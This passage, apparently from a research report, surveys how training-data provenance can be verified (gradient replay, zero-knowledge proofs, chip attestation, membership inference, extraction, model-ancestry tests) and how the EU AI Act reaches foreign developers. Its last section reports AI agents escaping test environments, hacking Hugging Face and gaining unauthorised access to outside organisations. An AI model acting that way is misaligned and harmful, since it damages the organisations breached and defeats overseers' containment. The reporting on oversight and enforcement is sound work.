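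Replay can also miss cheating, because an auditor has to tolerate rounding differences. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, studied how a company that pays a contractor to adapt a model can check that the contractor did the work as agreed. Their system compares gradients, the calculated directions in which to adjust the weights, and sets the tolerance from honest runs on different chips. None of the attacks they tried on it succeeded, and it added 14.3% to the computation. They also designed an attack that stays within an auditor's tolerance. It defeated three earlier methods, including a memorisation test like the one from 2023, in at least one setting each. They claim to detect only deviations that produce a large enough difference in the gradients.

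### Proving the whole computation

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. To prove a training run, the developer first commits to its data and starting weights. Software then turns each update into a very large set of equations, and the developer proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. The checker tests the equations at random points, where a false solution would almost certainly fail. A complete proof would establish that the final weights came only from the committed data and the declared method, which would rule out the secret additions that replay can miss.

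The difficulty is the amount of computation required. The table includes earlier results collected in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and three newer systems. Only the first four rows concern proofs of training.

| System | What it proves | Size of model | Time to prove | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT (2023) | Training of a simple statistical model | 1,000 weights | 10 minutes | 350 MB |
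| ZKAudit (2024) | One training update | 3.5 million weights | 5.5 minutes | 9 kB |
| Kaizen (2024) | One training update | 10.1 million weights | 15 minutes | 1.6 MB |
| Akgül and colleagues (2025) | One fine-tuning update | Small add-on to a language model | 17–31 seconds | 4–6 MB for the full run |
| Liang and colleagues (2026) | One test of a finished model | 1.1–1.5 billion weights | 41–59 seconds | 17–20 MB |
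| ZKPROV (2025) | A link between a signed dataset description and changed weights | 8 billion weights | 1.5 or 122 seconds | Not reported |

Checking a proof is far quicker than producing one, and takes about an eighth of a second for Kaizen. Proving times vary a lot with the design. Liu and Sharma quote less than a second per update for another system, zkDL, at 10 million weights.

Fine-tuning is easier to prove than full training because developers often use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only some small added ones. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes what it calls the first zero-knowledge proof system for LoRA fine-tuning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) goes further by committing to each data source's licence and to limits on how much of that source training may use, and by combining the proofs of all the updates into one. Its figures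 deserve some caution because the paper also has long passages on Wi-Fi sensing that have little to do with its method. The proof also starts from an existing model, so it can't show what went into that model.

A frontier run is far larger than the small GPT-2 run from 2023, which took 18,000 updates. Proving that many updates would take six months at Kaizen's speed, or five hours at one second each, in both cases for a network about a twelfth of GPT-2's size. The larger Olmo 3 model, itself well short of the frontier, has 258 times as many weights as that GPT-2 and used about 670 times as much text in pretraining, so it needed very roughly 170,000 times as much computation. If proving time grew in proportion to the training computation, even the faster system would need more than a thousand years on the same hardware. A developer could divide the work among thousands of machines, but would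 need them in addition to the machines that do the training.

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang are more optimistic in their June 2026 paper, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. The measured systems in the table are still far from zero-knowledge verification of frontier training.

### Proving something narrower

Two of the systems in the table handle much larger models because they don't prove training. In Liang and colleagues' system, the developer commits to its finished weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. The developer can't substitute another model or prepare for the test. This is useful for checking a claim about the model's ability, but a low error on a passage is only a hint that the model trained on it. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a guarantee of provenance. Their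 proving times are sums of separate measurements for each type of operation, not timings of a complete proof.

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, aim directly at provenance. Their example is a hospital that wants a chatbot's answers to come from a model trained on its approved records. The hospital signs a description of the dataset, including its Merkle-style root. The developer fine-tunes a model and calculates how much each layer's weights changed. It then combines those changes with numbers derived from the signed description, which produces a kind of fingerprint. When someone asks a question, the developer proves four things:

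- The hospital signed the description.
- The developer calculated the fingerprint correctly.
- The changes equal the new weights minus the old ones.
- The proof belongs to this question and answer.

None of these statements includes a training step. A developer could apparently obtain the hospital's signed description, fine-tune the model on something else, and calculate a valid fingerprint from the resulting changes. Namazi and colleagues say their method gives statistical assurance that the model had exposure to the claimed data. But in their formal test of soundness, a proof counts as forged only if it uses a description the hospital never signed. The method therefore seems to prove only that the developer had an approved description, not that it trained on the approved data.

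The experiment used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and 800 training examples. The paper gives a proof time of 1.45 seconds in one place and 122 seconds in another. Both times are short, but they aren't comparable with the time needed to prove training.

### Hardware attestation

A chip can provide evidence about training with much less computation. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip hashes the program it loads there and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If the program also hashes its data and the finished weights, a checker can link the program, data and weights to one another. The training runs as ordinary code, so nobody has to turn it into equations.

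Vandendriessche and colleagues describe three systems of this type. Atlas uses Intel's TDX technology and logs training steps in a ledger that nobody can edit afterwards. Laminator produces signed cards describing how a developer trained a model or how the model performs. AICert uses a separate security chip to record what software a computer started with, and links the settings and dataset hashes to the output weights. AICert supports only fine-tuning, in a preset software package.

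The main weakness is that the checker has to trust the chip. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from chips' sealed areas, for example by observing memory use or timing, and an attacker who obtained the signing key could attest to a run that never happened. The checker also has to trust the manufacturer, which may be difficult for a government verifying a foreign developer's training if the chip's designer is in the developer's country. Frontier runs are also harder to attest in practice, because the attestation has to cover thousands of chips and the traffic between them.

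For the next few years, combining hardware attestation with occasional re-runs of parts of the training looks more realistic for large models than a full zero-knowledge proof. An auditor who distrusts the hardware can repeat some of the training, and a developer that wants to cheat has to defeat both checks.

### An honest record of unlawful data

Even a perfect proof of training shows only which files a developer used, not whether the developer had the right to use them. Before the *Bartz* case, Anthropic could have hashed every pirated book, put the hashes in a Merkle tree and proved that it trained on exactly those files.

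Recording the licence beside each file doesn't solve this, because the licence may be wrong. Somebody can collect other people's articles, upload them as a dataset and label it free for any use. A developer that downloads the dataset in good faith will copy the label into its bill of materials, and signing the bill will protect the mistake from alteration. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, audited the licences and origins of widely used training datasets. According to Akgül and colleagues, the audit documented licensing and attribution problems, including missing or ambiguous records that made it hard to comply with the law. Dataset hosts may have corrected some of those records since, but a model trained before a correction still depends on the old record.

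A developer can at least preserve better evidence for whoever decides the legal question. It could keep the contract for each licensed archive and the robots.txt file from each site it crawled, and publish a Merkle root of them every month. A court could then verify that the record of permission existed before the lawsuit began. The court would still have to decide whether whoever gave permission owned the work, and whether the law required permission at all.

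## How outsiders can test what a finished model came from

An author or rival company that can't see a developer's records can still test the finished model. Some tests check for traces of particular training data, and others check for signs that the developer built it from someone else's model. The choice of test depends on how much of the model the outsider can access. Anyone can inspect all of an open-weight model. The owner of a closed model may let customers see the probability it gave each token, or only the text of its replies.

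| What the outsider has | Tests of training data | Tests of ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Text replies | Extracting memorised passages | Comparing answers with those of the suspected parent |
| Token probabilities | Also membership inference, dataset inference and checks for decoy text | Also checking for traces of the parent's training order |
| Weights | The same tests, without limits on queries | Also comparing the weights directly |

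### Testing for one document

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester runs a document through the model and averages the logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next. Training on a document raises these probabilities, so an unusually high average suggests that the developer trained the model on that document.

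Models can easily predict some text they never trained on. A standard copyright notice will score higher than a poem, even if the model trained on the poem and not the notice. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason the simple test produces so many false positives. A better test subtracts the score given by a reference model that did not train on the document. The likelihood ratio attack, one of the strongest versions, uses many reference models, some trained with the document and some without, and calculates which group the tested model's score fits better.

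Researchers usually summarise a test's accuracy as its AUC, the chance that it scores a random training document above a random document not used in training. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Early tests on language models seemed to work well, largely because of how researchers evaluated them. One popular benchmark counted Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training data and articles from 2023 onwards as unused. But articles from different years also use different words. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier, built by other researchers, that only counted words and never used the language model. It identified 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones, far better than the best real test. *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (2024) found similar differences in all six of the datasets it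 examined.

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using open models whose developers had published the shuffled order of their data. They took a checkpoint from partway through training and compared documents the model had already trained on with documents it would train on later. Six common tests, on five models with up to 2.8 billion weights, had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was reliably better than guessing.

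Either training on a text once leaves almost no trace, or these tests were too weak to find it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 reference models and using the likelihood ratio attack. Under normal training conditions, their best AUC was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and only 0.553 for one with a billion, so the trace exists but is faint. Repetition makes it clearer. When a smaller model made two passes over half as much data, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

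Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled experiment so far, reported in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They re-ran the 50-billion-token middle stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an Ai2 model with about a billion weights. They matched documents into 7,814 pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to insert into the training data, leaving the other out. Ai2's original model was an almost ideal reference because it had trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions.

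One reading of a new document raised the typical probability of its tokens by about 2% relative to its partner, for example from 30% to 30.7%. The effect varied widely between documents. The AUC was 0.767, but with the threshold set to flag 1% of unused documents, the test caught only 3.8% of the used ones. Adjusting the scores for each token's predictability and setting a separate threshold for each type of source raised the share caught to 31.4%. Real outsiders would do worse because they don't have such a good reference model.

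Banaei and colleagues also found that scientific papers they never inserted became about 4% more probable per token, because the model had trained on other papers from the same archive. An author who saw only that her paper had become more probable could easily mistake this for proof that the developer had used it.

### What the error rates mean in court

Suppose somebody tests a million documents, and a developer trained a model on 1% of them. The test correctly flags 20% of the documents used in training and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

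| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Not used | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 11,900 | 988,100 | 1,000,000 |

Only 2,000 of the 11,900 flags, or 17%, are right. In an American civil case the claimant generally has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, and an author whose only evidence is a flag falls well short of that. For half of its flags to be right, the test would have to flag no more than about 0.2% of unused documents. The example also assumes that the test catches more of the used documents than in Banaei and colleagues' basic result. If it caught 3.8% of them instead of 20%, fewer than 4% of its flags would be right.

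The chance that a developer used a flagged document depends partly on how likely the developer was to have used it in the first place, so a lawyer would be wrong to tell a jury that a test with a 1% false-positive rate is 99% certain. If internal emails show that the developer downloaded half of a pirate library that contained the book, the starting chance is 50% rather than 1%, and the same flag raises it to about 95%. Membership inference can therefore strengthen a case that already has other evidence, but it's a poor way to find new cases.

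The absence of a flag is even weaker evidence. In the example, it lowers the chance that the developer used a document from 1% to 0.8%.

### Testing for a whole collection

Publishers usually want to know whether a model trained on their archive rather than on one article. This is much easier to test, because dataset inference pools weak evidence from many documents. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They needed 14 pairs when the reference was a model retrained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was the published checkpoint from before the middle stage of training. After the model was turned into a chatbot, 89% of the average effect remained.

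Suitable unused documents are hard to find. A newspaper might compare its published articles with unpublished ones by the same reporters from the same weeks. The unpublished ones must have stayed private, or the developer may have trained on them too. They also shouldn't be rough drafts, because a test could then detect the editing rather than whether the model trained on the articles. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), which proposed the method for language models, criticised early tests for a similar error, detecting differences in the documents' dates.

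Nobody outside the company can train a reference model that closely matches a closed frontier model, so the estimate of 13 pairs is much too optimistic. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a version of the test that needs only the model's text replies, but it fails if the developer used less than half of the collection.

### Extracting memorised text

Sometimes a model reproduces a long passage word for word, which is far stronger evidence that it was trained on the text than a slightly raised probability. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) looked for such passages in 14 models. They tested 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used.

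They moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each position, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts. Even reaching 0.1% requires the model to give each of the 50 tokens a probability of about 87% on average.

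Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. One exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, with 96.3% of the text in extractable passages. The table shows how much of that book and of *Sandman Slim* remains extractable at stricter thresholds. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, is one of the writers who sued Meta.

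| Model | Book | Share extractable at 1% probability | At 50% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.26% |

A model can have a low average rate of memorisation and still have memorised nearly all of a particular book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, and a defendant could quote that figure accurately even though the model had memorised nearly all of *1984*. Cooper and colleagues also gave the model only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and, with a simple program that supplied the chapter headings, generated a nearly exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book. Whether memorised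 text makes the weights themselves count as a copy in law is a separate question.

The method has very few false positives. For books published after Llama's training, the only extractable passages were things like copyright notices and popular quotations. Similarly, when tested on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, Microsoft's Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books, could complete a passage from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama, both quoted in the book. A claimant should therefore rely on passages that appear nowhere else.

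This procedure needs token probabilities. Researchers have also extracted book text from closed commercial models using only the models' replies, though *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) cautions that this doesn't always work.

### Planting decoy text

Owners who plan ahead can make their work easier to detect by generating a unique sentence, hiding copies of it in their documents, and later running a membership test on it. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) gives examples, including "If you are the proprietary, you want an app in your organization store." The owner can also generate similar sentences and never publish them, which allows a fair comparison because the hidden and unpublished sentences don't differ in date or style.

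These traps work because they are repeated. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the test caught most individual papers once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times. But developers remove duplicates before training, which might delete the repeated copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore proposes fuzzy traps, whose copies differ slightly. A developer could still filter out such odd text, and traps don't help with work that a developer has already copied.

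### Comparing weights

Ancestry tests check whether one model descends from another. They matter when a company fine-tunes somebody else's model in breach of its licence and claims to have trained its own from scratch.

The tests are very accurate when both models' weights are available. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a method based on the fact that training starts from random numbers. Each layer of a model contains thousands of components called hidden units, whose order depends on that random start. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in place. The tester finds the most similar unit in the second model for each unit in the first, then checks whether the matching units are in the same positions. If the models had separate random starts, the matching units will be in a random order.

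The result is an exact p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would match at least this well by chance. Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The test still worked on a model that had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as its parent was originally trained on. Zhu and colleagues also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral AI, descends from Meta's Llama 2.

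Someone who knows about this test can defeat it by shuffling the hidden units, which doesn't change the model's output. Zhu and colleagues' second test matches the two models' units twice, using two sets of values that a copier would have to shuffle together, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It also separated the related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones, and still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch. But unlike the first test's p-values, its p-values have no mathematical guarantee.

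Pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller, can also hide the model's ancestry. *AttnDiff* (2026) found that some older weight-based fingerprints failed after heavy pruning. Its own method, which compares how models distribute attention across a text, still gave similarities of at least 0.9879. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) argues that existing fingerprints fail in many comparisons.

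### Comparing behaviour

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only a model's replies, so outsiders can use it when the company selling access to a suspected copy won't hand over the weights. The tester gives the suspected copy and its possible parent thousands of random prompts and counts how often both produce the same next token. The tester then compares the suspected copy with unrelated control models in the same way. If the suspected copy matches the possible parent significantly more often than it matches any control, the tester concludes that it is a descendant.

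On two collections with more than 600 models in total, the test found 80–90% of the real links, and 90–95% of the links it reported were real. With more prompts, it found more of the real links but also more false ones, because it began to detect similarities that had other causes. Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four random controls in the more varied collection, fewer than 10% of the reported links were real.

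A successor, *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the parent consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model doesn't. A suspect model that makes the same unusual mistakes is probably related, for the same reason that a teacher suspects copying when two pupils share a strange wrong answer. With 1% of unrelated pairs wrongly flagged, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs, compared with 19.4% for Nikolić and colleagues' method.

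Much of this gap arose because the parent often received plain-text prompts while the suspect received prompts formatted as a chat. When Zhang and colleagues used plain text for both, the best older method detected 81.6% and Stemma 89.8%. Neither team tested its method against a company deliberately trying to evade it. Zhang and colleagues say their scores should not be the sole basis for enforcement, which is sensible because someone screening thousands of unrelated models at a 1% error rate would make dozens of false accusations.

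*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that gives much stronger evidence by using the order of the parent's training data. A model's memory of earlier training text fades as training continues. The parent's developer therefore samples its training examples, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one, and checks whether examples from later in the parent's training tend to get higher probabilities. If the developer shuffled its data at random, an unrelated model could show this pattern only by chance.

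The correlation is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but it is clear with enough examples. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was at most one in a hundred million in all but six cases. The evidence was weakest for three models that had become much worse at predicting text than their parents. More training weakens the evidence but doesn't necessarily remove it. After one model had trained on 2.3 trillion further tokens, the p-value was still below one in ten thousand, though the test needed 256 million tokens of queries.

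The test also found an apparent mistake in the public documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use. The documentation says that the developers removed duplicates from the training data, but the model's memory of the training order strongly suggests that the developers trained it on the version with duplicates.

Only someone who knows the order in which the parent model saw its training data can run this test. A developer that keeps the order secret can run it privately, but a court would want an independent check. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

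### Detecting distillation

Zhu and colleagues' tests classify a distilled model as independent because it has its own random starting weights and copied none from another model. A finding of independence therefore can't rule out distillation by the Chinese developers that US agencies accuse of it. To detect distillation, testers have to look at the outputs.

*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) collects answers from the suspect and from other models, then tests whether the suspected teacher assigns unusually high probability to the suspect's answers. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) trains two groups of comparison models, one on the teacher's reasoning and one on independent answers, and checks which group the suspect resembles. Both approaches need careful thresholds. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) warns that with about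 200 prompts, even a negligible difference can look statistically significant for an undistilled model. Its method flags a model as distilled only if two separate sets of prompts clear a stricter threshold and point to the same teacher.

Resemblance to a teacher model can have innocent explanations too. People post ChatGPT's answers online, so a developer that crawls recent web pages will train on some of them without querying OpenAI. Two models may also have learned from the same third model. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models with similar data can behave more alike than a parent model and its descendant. The teacher's usage logs, which show who sent the queries, are probably better evidence than any current test of the finished model.

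### Proving that nothing else was used

A convincing positive result shows that the developer trained on an item or a close copy of it, but not where the copy came from. The test therefore can't distinguish a scanned book from a pirated one.

Negative results are much weaker evidence than positive ones. Meta trained its Llama models on Books3, which includes the play *M. Butterfly*, yet Cooper and colleagues could extract almost nothing from the play except the copyright notice. Someone who relied on their test alone might have concluded that Meta never used the play.

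No test can show that a developer used only the sources it declared, because testers can only check for items they already have. The plaintiffs who doubted Meta's list of nine magazine issues could test a tenth issue, which might show that the list was incomplete. But however many negative results they got, Meta could still have used material they hadn't tested.

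## How European regulators reach developers based elsewhere

Tests on a finished model can't show that a developer has declared all its sources of training data, so regulators need the developer's own records. European regulators can demand these records from companies abroad under two main laws. The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to many foreign companies that handle personal data about people in the EU. Both laws work much better against companies that want European customers.

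### Entering the EU market

The AI Act covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, whether or not they are established in the EU. This rule is in Article 2(1)(a), as Quintais explains in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (2025). Suppose a developer in Singapore trains a model there and sells access to customers in Germany:

1. The developer places the model on the EU market when it first supplies the model there in the course of business. Supplying it free also counts, and the Act's preamble mentions downloads as well as APIs, the interfaces through which a customer's software queries a model.
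2. Before doing so, the developer must appoint a representative established in the EU by written mandate, under the rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*.
3. It must also write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish the training-content summary.
4. The AI Office can then ask the developer or its representative for records, and the Commission can fine the developer if it refuses.

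The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation and answers the AI Office's questions. This gives the AI Office a contact in Europe, but the representative is unlikely to have the weights or training data. Open-source developers don't need a representative unless their model poses "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

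### Whether a recital can extend copyright rules abroad

Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for respecting opt-outs from data mining. The article doesn't mention training outside the EU, but Recital 106, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles, states that any provider on the EU market should comply wherever the copying for training took place. The aim is to prevent providers from gaining an advantage by applying lower copyright standards.

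Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, borrows an example from Alexander Peukert. A company trains a model in Japan, where the law on data mining is more permissive, ignores European authors' opt-outs, and then offers the model in the EU. If recital 106 is taken at face value, the company has breached the AI Act even though it obeyed Japanese law.

Quintais thinks the company has done nothing wrong. Recitals aren't binding and can't create duties. The article requires compliance with EU copyright law, which applies only to copying in the EU, so the company broke no EU rule in Japan. He also argues that training a model and putting it on the market are separate acts, so putting a model on the EU market can't bring its training under EU rules. Meta and Google supported the project he wrote this for, and both would benefit if he is right. He says he worked in academic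 independence.

Other lawyers treat recital 106 as a condition for entering the EU market, like the EU's rules for toys or machinery made abroad, rather than as regulation of what anyone does in Japan. Freshfields, a law firm, says the copyright passages appear to be aimed at preventing a "race to the bottom" in AI training. Peukert has discussed a compromise in which the duty applies only if the developer scraped websites on servers in the EU. Quintais objects that this would be hard to apply, because content delivery networks keep copies of popular pages on servers around the world and it may not be known which copy a crawler took.

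The market-entry view seems to be the stronger reading of the AI Act. If the duty covered only copying in the EU, a developer that did all its crawling and training in Texas would need a policy that covered almost nothing, and legislators evidently wanted to prevent that. A recital can't create a duty, but judges use recitals to choose between possible readings of an article. Quintais's best reply is that a company should not face a large fine based on a non-binding recital, and the Court of Justice might well agree with him.

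The European Parliament wants a clearer rule, but its recommendations are not law. Parliament's *Protecting copyrighted work and the EU's creative sector* reports that members voted by 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, for recommendations that would apply EU copyright law to every generative AI system on the EU market, wherever its developer trained it. The committee text behind the vote, Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), also calls for an itemised list of every protected work used in training. If a developer wasn't fully transparent, courts would presume under certain conditions that it had used the work in question, and the developer would have to prove otherwise.

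Even if recital 106 has the full effect it appears to have, it doesn't make the training in Japan a copyright infringement. The developer would owe the EU a fine but wouldn't owe the author anything. Authors can complain to the AI Office, but Quintais notes that they can't sue under the Act.

### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission, acting largely through the AI Office, has three powers of increasing severity, with fines to back them up.

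| Provision | Power | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and information | Technical documentation, and anything else needed to assess compliance |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model, directly or through independent experts | The model, through APIs or other technical means, including source code |
| Article 93 | Request measures | Steps to comply or reduce risk, and restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
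| Article 101 | Impose fines | Up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Article 91 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, lets regulators request documents that are more informative than the public summary. An annex to the Act requires the technical documentation to describe the type and provenance of the training data, how the developer obtained and selected it, and how many data points it contains. A developer that publishes only a vague summary must therefore have a fuller account ready for the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline.

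Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it has received is insufficient to judge compliance, or if it is investigating systemic risk. The article mentions source code but not weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, allows the Commission to request access to the weights as well as the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Evaluators may inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs, and may get every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that it can't see what the evaluators test.

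The AI Office can therefore get access to the weights, but the developer may not have to hand over a copy. Evaluators could work on the developer's own machines, which the developer would surely prefer to sending out such a valuable file. A provider might also argue that the Commission can't use an implementing regulation to add to the powers in the Act, but that argument looks weak because Article 92 already allows "further appropriate technical means and tools".

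Whether the AI Office can obtain datasets is less clear, because neither Article 92 nor the regulation mentions them. Article 92 concerns access to the model, and the training dataset isn't part of the model. The AI Office would have a better case under Article 91, by arguing that it needs some of the data as "additional information" to check the copyright policy or the summary. That wording would easily cover a request for a list of crawled domains or a search of the crawl logs, but probably not a request for the full dataset, unless the AI Office could explain why a narrower request wouldn't be enough.

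The Act's preamble also discourages such a request. Under the passage given in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 108*, the AI Office should monitor compliance without checking the training data work by work. An illustrator who complains that a developer used her drawing therefore can't expect the AI Office to look for it. But a provider that relies on Quintais's argument against recital 106 would have to accept that recital 108 isn't binding either.

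Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to reduce systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious concern about it. The Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence appears sufficient at first sight.

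### The maximum fine

The maximum fine for a provider with an annual turnover of €20 billion is 3% of turnover, or €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million.

The same maximum applies to a provider that refuses to hand over information. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a Lawfare article, gives a lower one for refusing information or access: 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. That would be €200 million for the same company. But Article 101, in the European Commission's edition, contains no such tier. It lists four grounds for a fine and applies one cap to all of them:

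- breaking the Act's rules
- failing to answer a request for information, or answering it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly
- failing to take a requested measure
- failing to give access for an evaluation

The lower figures match a different provision, Article 99(5), which concerns misleading information given to national authorities and certification bodies. If refusing carried a lower fine than breaking the rules, a developer with something to hide could save money by saying nothing. The actual text offers no such saving, although the Commission must still set a fine proportionate to what the company did.

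Providers and the Commission may disagree about whose turnover counts. Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover and doesn't mention the corporate group. OpenAI names its Irish subsidiary as the provider of GPT-6 Astra, so it could argue that only the subsidiary's revenue counts. The Commission would presumably reply that the American parent developed the model, or borrow the rule in EU competition law that treats a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as one business.

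Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It generally has five years from the end of the conduct to act, so a company can't escape a fine for past conduct simply by leaving the market. Each new information request restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

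### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU and so sees the process from their side.

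The Commission sent two groups of requests, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In the first, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said these companies had not published the training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The second group was about safety and went to developers of the most advanced models, whom Virkkunen did not name. The Commission asked them how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing the weights, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release.

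According to Euractiv, if a company ignores a request, the Commission would first send another, and could then fine the company for failing to respond. This resembles EU competition procedure, where the Commission often starts with a simple request and follows it with a binding decision if necessary.

The copyright requests may have contributed to the sharp rise in published training summaries during 2026, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the general threat of fines and the release of new models.

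### Incidents with models under test

The safety requests followed several incidents in which AI agents left their test environments. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (14 October 2026), summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), reports that an OpenAI agent escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and that a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It also reports that the AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more. According to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had also entered three companies' systems during a test.

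Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. The case against coverage is that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Quintais likewise describes models in research before commercial release as largely exempt. A developer that never released the escaped model also arguably never became its provider.

The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from "development" as well as from release and use. The exemption in Article 2(8) also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. It is debatable whether an agent breaking out of a simulated environment counts as such a test, because the developer didn't intend one but the agent reached Hugging Face's actual computers.

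Whether the Act applies may depend on the model. If a developer later sells the model that escaped, the incident is clearly relevant to whether it assessed the risks properly. The Act's reach is doubtful for a model that a company builds and uses only internally, and OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly keep their most powerful models that way. But the Commission doesn't need to settle whether the Act covers the incident before asking for information, because both companies have other models on the EU market and a containment failure is evidence about how well their safety procedures work in general. An information request therefore has a stronger legal basis than a fine for the incident itself.

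Commission officials have spoken as if they have no such doubts. On 11 September, spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, reports that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

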